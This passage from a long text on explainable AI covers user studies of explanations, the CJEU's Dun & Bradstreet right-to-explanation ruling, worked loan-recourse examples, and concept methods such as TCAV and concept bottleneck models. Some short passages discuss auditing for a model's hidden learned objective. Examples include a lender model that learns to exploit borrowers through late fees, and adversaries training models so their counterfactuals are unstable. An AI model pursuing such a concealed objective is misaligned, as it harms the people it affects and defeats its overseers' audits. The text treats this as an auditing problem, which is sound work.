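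The highlighted words in such a study may be misleading, and a completely faithful explanation might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model that people could read in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from the model, which added up a few weighted features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation could account for differences between the groups.

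Participants who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but no more inclined to follow the good ones. In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's price for them was much too high. Participants who saw the weights were less likely to correct this error than the others. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by adding a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Readable models of the kind Rudin recommends can therefore make an error harder to notice, at least for lay people who aren't looking for one.

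Recent clinical research has not overturned these results, partly because so little of it is strong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%). In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the last improvement was not statistically significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust. Such a survey can't show whether clinicians would trust the right predictions.

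Some results look much better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But they read the same scans twice, always with the heatmaps the second time, so familiarity could explain part of both gains. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a benefit from explanations, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who always followed the advice would have scored perfectly.

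A stricter test gives clinicians wrong explanations without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) took explanations that listed how much each feature had contributed to a recommended insulin dose, and shuffled the features and contributions. Experts checked that the results made no clinical sense. If clinicians' confidence rises as much with these explanations as with the correct ones, their content isn't what persuades them. The study covered only ten cases, too few to settle the question, but larger trials could easily copy the design.

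### Validation before use, and explanations for auditors

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope to doctors making decisions about individual patients. They recommended validating the model thoroughly instead, on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. The studies of over-reliance mostly support them, and a test at another hospital doesn't depend on a busy doctor noticing that a heatmap looks odd.

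DeGrave and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the COVID-19 detectors. They consider explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, because some shortcuts work equally well at a second hospital. The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different users. DeGrave's team used explanations before deployment, had time to study many images and confirmed their suspicions by editing X-rays, none of which requires a heatmap beside every diagnosis. The COVID-19 study supports explanations for people who audit a model, while Jabbour and colleagues' study counts against relying on them to protect patients after deployment.

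According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees AI software in health care, has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. This puts some of the burden of checking models on clinicians, which helps only if they can recognise bad reasoning. Developers may respond with explanations that nobody has tested for whether they help clinicians do this. *IHRAS* (2025), which describes a system for writing reports on chest X-rays, says that Grad-CAM lets clinicians check whether the model's decisions are anatomically plausible, and presents this as complying with transparency requirements. A regulator could instead ask for evidence that clinicians reject more of the model's wrong answers when they have the explanation.

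The same measure would suit an audit for hidden objectives. An explanation helps only if it widens the gap between how often people accept sound answers and how often they accept faulty ones. If it makes people more confident in a faulty model, they would be better off without it, yet researchers who count trust as success would record this harm as a benefit. LIME's explanations of the wolf and husky classifier were useful because fewer students trusted the classifier after seeing them.

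Auditors have an advantage over the clinicians in these studies because they expect that something may be wrong. The note about unusual apartments suggests that directing people's attention can remove some of the harm, but in that case participants were told where to look. An auditor searching for an unknown objective would still have to work out, from something like a few bones highlighted on a heatmap, that the model was estimating age.

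## A refused phone contract: the right to an explanation and counterfactual recourse

Someone who applies for credit usually learns about a model only after it has hurt their application. They may then want to know what they can challenge or change. EU law gives them a right to an explanation. A leading ruling on what this right includes came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

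### CK and the "equal weighting" answer

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment had rated her as unable to afford it. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

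The company had sent her a score and said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had reached the score. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling, and it decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing further.

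CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information she had received, but the opposite according to the assessment behind the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that the company provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the stated rule fitted them. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the law required all this.

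### What the Court requires

The ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making worked and of its result. It reasoned mainly that people can hardly use their Article 22 right to contest such a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

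The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. It must also explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it sent to CK.

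The Court suggested, but did not require, one form of explanation that might suffice. For profiling like CK's, a national court could find it intelligible enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal standard. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why a person with very good credit was refused a €10 contract. The Court did not give CK everything she would need to check an explanation herself, because a company can still keep its formula from an applicant. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian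 rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman claimed in 2016 that it would in effect create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it gave people only a limited right to be informed about how a system works. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

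Courts also disagreed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not the reasons for an individual result. General weights can mislead the person who receives them, because a model might give income half the weight overall while a poor credit history decides that person's case. An adviser to the CJEU had argued in an earlier case that people should get both kinds of information. The 2025 ruling supports this broader view because it covers the result of the particular decision, but national courts must still decide how much detail this requires.

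### Duties to explain in 2026

The main rules for credit decisions differ in when they apply and what they give the applicant.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences; usually also human review and a chance to contest the decision |
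| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A check of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
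| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or takes another adverse action | Specific and accurate reasons |

The word "solely" in the GDPR might have exempted credit agencies, because the phone operator, not the agency, turns the customer away. The CJEU closed most of this gap in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA. Górski explains that producing a score counts as a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold, requiring only that automated processing be involved.

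The AI Act's date is less clear. In July 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that postponed many duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the postponed uses. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies written before the amendment. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a page by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that this general starting date remains in place.

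Article 86 therefore seems to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that it has no duty to explain its decisions under Article 86 until December 2027. This may matter little for loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive will apply to loans instead.

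The amendment did not change the GDPR. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the European Commission proposed two separate regulations in November 2025. The one adopted in July concerns the AI Act and some product rules. The other contains the proposed changes to the GDPR, so anyone relying on Articles 15 and 22 should check its current status.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to send an adverse-action notice with their reasons when they refuse credit. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interpreted this duty in Circular 2026-03, issued in May 2026, and confirmed that lenders can't excuse vague reasons by saying that their model is uninterpretable. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools, and the column may have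 the wrong year, because the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03 on the same subject in May 2022. The report therefore needs confirmation from the CFPB. A US notice can be less useful than a counterfactual, because a lender can give a reason such as "income too low" without stating how much income would have been enough.

None of these rules specifies an explanation method. To help companies choose one, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They asked ChatGPT for initial scores, then revised them all using the research literature. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, got 5 for naming only features that affect the output but 1 for stability, which means that similar applicants may get very different explanations. SHAP got 5 for not leaving out relevant features,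 which is hard to reconcile with Anna's loan, where SHAP gave debt a value of 0 although the model used it. Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores only compare the methods with one another and do not prove compliance.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without opening the model. Given an applicant x and a desired output y′, the method looks for a similar applicant x′ whom the model would have treated differently. It does this by minimising

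λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from the desired output y′, and the second is the distance between x′ and the real applicant. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The algorithm raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

For example, suppose a bank measures money in units of €10,000 and computes

score = 2 × income − debt

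The bank approves anyone with a score of at least 5. Ben earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, so his score is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and the bank refuses him. If only his income can change, by r units of €10,000, the algorithm minimises λ(2r − 1)² + r. The minimum is at r = 1/2 − 1/(8λ). With λ = 1, the suggested rise is €3,750, which would bring Ben's score to 4.75, and the bank would still refuse him. With λ = 10, the suggested rise is €4,875, and as λ grows it approaches €5,000. The explanation is then "you would have received the loan if you had earned €5,000 more".

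Ben could also have reached 5 in other ways:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| €5,000 more income | 2 × 3.5 − 2 = 5 |
| €10,000 less debt | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 |
| €2,500 more income and €5,000 less debt | 2 × 3.25 − 1.5 = 5 |

Which of these is closest depends on how the bank measures distance. In plain euros, the change in income is the smallest. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If debts vary four times as much as incomes, a €10,000 change in debt counts the same as a €2,500 change in income, so Ben would be told to reduce his debt.

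A counterfactual fits the CJEU's hint well. Ben doesn't need to understand the formula, and the counterfactual is true of the model the bank used. A SHAP value wouldn't show him what would have changed the decision.

### From a different applicant to actions a person can take

A counterfactual can involve an impossible change, such as becoming younger. Researchers therefore also study recourse, meaning actions a person can take, such as cancelling credit cards.

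Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) turned this into a different search. Instead of the closest person, their method finds the cheapest action a from a set A(x) of actions that are possible for the applicant:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) ≥ t and a ∈ A(x)

Here t is the score needed for approval. The set leaves out impossible changes and limits the others to realistic amounts. Sometimes no action in the set raises the score to t. If Ben can earn at most €3,000 more and pay off at most €3,000 of debt, his best possible score is 4 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 4.9. Ustun and colleagues' method for linear models can establish that an applicant has no recourse. A lender can also run it on all its applicants to count how many have none.

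The calculation still assumes that Ben can change one feature while the others stay the same. Karimi and colleagues objected that acting to change one feature can change others too. Suppose that people who earn more also borrow more, perhaps because they move to a more expensive flat, and that each extra unit of income brings half a unit of debt. If Ben follows the original advice and earns €5,000 more, his debt rises by €2,500. His score is then 2 × 3.5 − 2.25 = 4.75, and the bank refuses him again.

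Causal recourse includes such effects by using a model of how the features influence one another. For Ben, this is

debt = 0.5 × income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects his debt. The method first works out u from his present situation, which gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. It then changes his income by r, keeps u the same and recalculates his debt. His score becomes 4 + 2r − 0.5r, so he needs r = 2/3, or about €6,700. If he would instead use half of any extra income to repay debt, his score would be 4 + 2.5r and he would need only €4,000.

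The result is only as good as the causal model, and banks rarely know how a raise would affect a particular customer's debts. But the original advice, which leaves causes out, still depends on the causal assumption that a higher income has no effect on debt.

Good recourse should also make the applicant more likely to repay. Ben could borrow €10,000 privately from his brother and use it to pay off his recorded debt. His score would then reach 5, although he would owe as much as before.

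### Choosing among true explanations

Many counterfactuals can be true at once, and the bank chooses which one to report. In the adversarial context that Bordt and colleagues describe, the bank could mention Ben's income and leave out that a different postcode would also have changed the decision.

Offering several different counterfactuals would help, but the bank would still choose them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes a stronger remedy, "what-if" access, which would let applicants run the model on a limited number of inputs of their own choice. Ben could then enter a different postcode himself. Companies may object that such queries expose proprietary information. One possible compromise, modelled on the CJEU's solution for trade secrets, is for a court or authority to run the queries for the applicant.

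### Advice that stops working

By the time Ben has found a better job, other things in his life may have changed too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a similar case. A 32-year-old earning $50,000 has $4,000 in her account, and the bank tells her she needs $14,000. She plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year, so she will have enough at 34.

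Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and has a higher income. She can't tell from the explanation whether either is true. Both may be false if the bank uses a complicated model such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can have a very irregular boundary between approval and refusal. She might also assume that people much like her would get the same advice, but the explanation doesn't show that either, and it could be false for the same reason.

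Günther and colleagues therefore propose explanation cards, which state when the advice holds. In one of their examples, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the applicant needs to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it to get the loan. The card adds that larger savings work too, and that housing makes no difference. But the advice stops working if the applicant also opens a checking account, which few people would guess without the card. A new job or more dependants might also change the result.

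Each card rests on a mathematical guarantee. A counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the model approves everyone. Ben's counterfactual isn't stable, because with an income of €35,000 and a debt of €20,000 he would have exactly 5 points, and one more euro of debt would take him below the threshold. Any method that finds the closest counterfactual will tend to have this problem, because the closest successful applicant is one who only just succeeds.

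The bank could instead advise Ben to earn €40,000, which would give him 6 points. It could then guarantee approval as long as his income stays above €37,500 and his debt below €25,000, since even at these limits his score is 2 × 3.75 − 2.5 = 5. Ben would need twice the increase in income, but he would have room for small setbacks.

A card covers only the model in use when the bank writes it. Suppose the bank later retrains the model and the weight on income drops from 2 to 1.8. With an income of €35,000, Ben would then score 4.3 points and be refused, while with €40,000 he would score 5.2 and be approved. A safety margin partly protects him against changes in the model, but only a promise from the bank to honour its advice for a fixed period would remove the risk.

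### Why an explanation may not support a challenge

Recourse assumes that the bank was right to refuse Ben and that he has to change. But he may think the bank made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "contestability" for the problem of helping people correct mistaken decisions, and argue that explanation methods help with it much less than researchers have assumed.

They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong by the bank's own standards. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose chance of repayment is above 90%. The refusal is normatively incorrect if Ben would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if people with his features repay more than 90% of the time but the model estimated a lower rate. A refusal can be normatively incorrect without being epistemically incorrect, for example if Ben's prospects were poor but he would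 have won the lottery and repaid the loan.

Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved someone almost identical to Ben. He might argue that such similar people deserve the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if he is right, the counterfactual establishes only that the model makes at least one error somewhere near Ben, which could be approving the other person. This is weak evidence, because most models make errors somewhere. Similar people also don't always deserve the same decision. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only one of them can legally sign the contract.

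LIME has an even weaker role in their analysis. It might show that asking for a larger loan would raise Ben's estimated chance of repayment, which seems absurd. Such a result can show that the estimate for some case similar to his is wrong, but correcting that estimate might not change any decision.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a refusal. The simplest is an error in the data. If the bank's records still show €10,000 of debt that Ben has paid off, his correct score is 5 and the bank's model would approve the loan. To show this, he needs to see his data and rerun the model with the correction. He may also have evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job.

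The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally accurate models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers at the start, and different choices can produce models that have the same overall accuracy but disagree about Ben. Suppose 60% of them would refuse him and 40% would approve him. If he deserves the loan, 60% are wrong, and if he doesn't, 40% are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about him.

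This is a good reason for the bank to review his case. It doesn't mean his refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the calculation concerns a model drawn at random before anyone knows its decision. If Ben is a bad risk, every model that refused him was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to such evidence, and that explanations from XAI methods alone don't satisfy the right to contest a decision. They acknowledge that training many models and reviewing extra documents would be expensive, but respond that a company that can't support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. They also assume that the bank wants to correct its mistakes, and leave open who would provide the evidence if it doesn't.

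Freiesleben and colleagues' results concern mistaken predictions, so counterfactuals may still support other kinds of challenge. If a different age or address would have changed the decision, Ben may be able to argue that the bank discriminated against him, even if the model predicted repayment accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside. In CK's case, the strongest evidence was that the company had told her that her credit was very good.

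### Justifications instead of technical explanations

Górski thinks lenders should stop giving customers technical explanations. He cites earlier research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages with the most important words highlighted. He draws a comparison with court rulings, where people expect a judge to give the relevant facts and laws, and an argument that connects them to the outcome, rather than describe how neurons fired to produce the verdict. He calls a system that gives reasons like a judge's "justifiable AI".

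This would probably be easier for Ben to use than a list of weights, and he would learn which rule or contract term the bank relied on. But someone can write a good justification for a decision that the model based on other factors. In Górski's account of the US case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the courts accepted that a secret algorithm for predicting reoffending could remain unexplained because the decision had a separate rationale. A bank could likewise cite Ben's debts to justify refusing him when the model had relied on his postcode.

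Courts address this through appeals, where a higher court can overturn a ruling if the stated reasons don't support it, whatever the judge was really thinking. If a bank similarly had to approve Ben whenever its stated reasons turned out to be insufficient, a false justification would at least have consequences. That rule alone wouldn't meet the CJEU's standard, because the Court requires an account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied.

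### What an auditor would need beyond the legal right

These rights are meant to give one person a usable account of one decision. An explanation can do this and still reveal nothing about the model's learned objective. Suppose a lender trains a model to maximise profit, and the model learns to favour people who will struggle to pay and run up late fees. Ben's counterfactual, that €5,000 more income would have got him the loan, would still be correct. The exploited borrowers would have received their loans, so they would have little reason to ask for an explanation.

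An investigator would have to compare many applicants, including successful ones. In the Dutch childcare benefits cases that Górski mentions, automated risk assessments contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and this kind of discrimination is hard to recognise from a single file. For such an investigation, the most useful proposal in CK's case is the expert's list of scores, because an investigator could use it to check whether the stated rule also fits other people's results. Authorities have more access than applicants. The GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their work, and the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities inspect source code in some cases. They could use this material for an audit, but they would still need a method for finding an objective that nobody has described.

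As part of an audit, an authority could use recourse methods to compute counterfactuals for thousands of applicants and look for features that often change decisions but shouldn't. It would need to run the model itself and check that the results are stable, because research that Günther and colleagues cite shows that an adversary can train a model to have unstable counterfactuals. The search is much easier for a loan model, whose inputs are a fixed list of named columns, than for a language model. There are countless ways to reword a question, and investigators may not know which change would bring out the behaviour they are looking for.

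## Testing whether a network uses a human concept: stripes and zebras

People can readily name a loan model's inputs, such as income and debt, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel represents "striped". A heatmap can show that the classifier used a zebra's flank, but not whether it used the stripes, the colour or the outline. Concept methods look for properties like "striped" in the network's internal activations.

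### Matching single units to labelled concepts

The simplest place to look is a single unit, which in a convolutional network means one filter. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every unit with 1,197 concepts, using images with labels for colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on all the images and record the unit's activation at every position.
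2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and keep the region above it.
3. Compare this region with the one that carries the concept's label, using the same intersection over union (IoU) as Saporta and colleagues, but adding up the areas over the whole dataset before dividing.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. A unit's region can cover only 0.5% of all positions, so even a perfect detector gets a low score for a common concept. If an object filled 5% of the images' area and the unit's whole region lay inside it, the IoU would be only 0.1. Two regions of equal size, by contrast, reach 0.04 by sharing about 8% of their area.

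Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, an image network, trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units (76%) and accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of those. A little over half of that layer's units therefore had a label that people accepted, compared with about a fifth in the first layer. Network Dissection gives a low score to any unit that responds to something outside its list of concepts.

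These matches might have been an accident, if almost any combination of units would match some concept. To test this, the researchers rotated the representation. Suppose one unit has activation a for dogs and another has activation b for cars. A rotation could replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. This loses no information, because you can recover a and b from the new values, but each new unit responds to both dogs and cars. A random rotation of all 256 units reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, so the original units match concepts far more often than they would by chance.

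However, a network may use stripes even if it has no stripe unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained AlexNet's upper layers on a rotated representation, in which each unit is a mixture of the original ones, and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation.

A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by setting units to zero in a larger scene classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The table shows how accurately the classifier then told ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

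| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is good evidence that the network relies partly on these features. But units that were important for at most one class matched concepts less well than units that were important for many. A fault that affects a single class could therefore be in the units that are hardest to label.

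### TCAV on five zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for concepts in combinations of units. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), lets a user define a concept with a set of pictures and measures how a class score responds to it. For stripes and zebras, it works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
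2. Run them all through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations f(x).
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept vector v has length 1, stands at right angles to this surface and points towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where h is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the zebra score. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly towards "striped".
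5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

If the classifier in step 3 succeeds, the layer contains information about stripes, but the network may not use it. The derivative in step 4 tests whether that information affects the zebra score.

As an example, take a layer with only two units, a concept vector v = (0.8, 0.6) and five zebra pictures:

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
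|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 |
| 5 | (1, −3) | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on their size, so it would still be 0.8 if the four positive values were all 0.001.

A score of 0.8 means little by itself, because a meaningless direction can also score high. The direction (0.6, −0.8) gives 0.6 on the same five pictures, and its opposite gives 0.4. If all five gradients pointed roughly the same way, most random directions would score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each with a new set of random pictures. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted", which had a high score for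 zebras in one layer.

TCAV showed that "striped" mattered to how two widely used image networks classified zebras, and "red" to how they classified fire engines. It also showed that the "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although none of the labels mentioned gender.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could check TCAV's answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs and trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV's scores closely followed the results. When 50 people tried to tell from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. However,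 the researchers already knew which two concepts to give TCAV, because they had set up the choice between picture and caption.

The concept vector captures whatever the user's examples have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. A user can isolate a concept better by replacing the random pictures with related ones, such as dotted and meshed textures when testing for stripes. Like gradient heatmaps, TCAV can also miss a concept when the class score has levelled off.

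### What TCAV found in an eye-disease model

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For the concepts, they used the signs that doctors look for when grading the disease. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors use for that level, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists as scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina, and new blood vessels with scar tissue. It gave a low score to beaded veins, which don't indicate level 4.

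The results for level 1 were more useful because they disagreed with medical practice. One kind of aneurysm had a fairly high score, although it is more typical of level 2. This was consistent with a known error, in which the model often graded level 1 as level 2. The doctor working with the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1, but TCAV offers no direct way to do this. The evidence comes from one expert and one model. Still, TCAV suggested a reason for the error that the doctor could assess, which a heatmap of the retina might not have done.

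### Models that predict concepts first

A developer who already knows the relevant concepts can build them into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two parts. The first part predicts concepts from the image, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and the second predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can change the value predicted for it and see how the predicted severity changes.

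They compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training teaches the second part with the true concepts. Sequential training teaches it with the finished first part's predictions. Joint training teaches both parts at once by minimising

error on the task + λ × error on the concepts

The X-ray model used 10 concepts and graded severity from 0 to 3. The bird model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour, to classify birds into 200 species.

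| Model | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the bird concepts from an ordinary network's activations, as TCAV does, about 9% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. If the relevant concepts are known beforehand, building them into the network seems more reliable than looking for them after training.

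Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck also gave some protection against spurious features. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so the bottleneck models trained on each concept against many backgrounds and were less likely to associate it with any one of them.

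### Information that leaks through the concept scores

Koh and colleagues trained one of the X-ray models jointly with a very small λ, so training gave little weight to predicting the concepts correctly. Replacing this model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. The second part of the model had learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

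This is called leakage, and it can happen because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. For example, crows and ravens both have black wings, so knowing that a bird has black wings doesn't help to tell them apart. But if the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens, the second part can tell the species from the score. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

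I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is uncertainty in bits, y is the label, c is the concept as a yes or no, and ĉ is its score. If crows and ravens are equally common, the yes or no leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Joint training encourages leakage, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found it even when the first part had finished training before the task was introduced. Leakage occurred with concepts irrelevant to the task, and it increased with the number of random concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". Leakage doesn't make the model less accurate, so a developer may not notice it.

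One remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the second part, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc restriction. This removes the small differences between scores, but it may make the model less accurate if its concepts are incomplete. Other designs let some information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing such models to rely on the concepts alone can substantially hurt their performance.

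A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the worst design 0.108, with one training run each. The lowest score was 0.002, but only because that design predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Someone who read the concepts as that model's reasons would have been wrong.

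### Finding concepts that nobody has named

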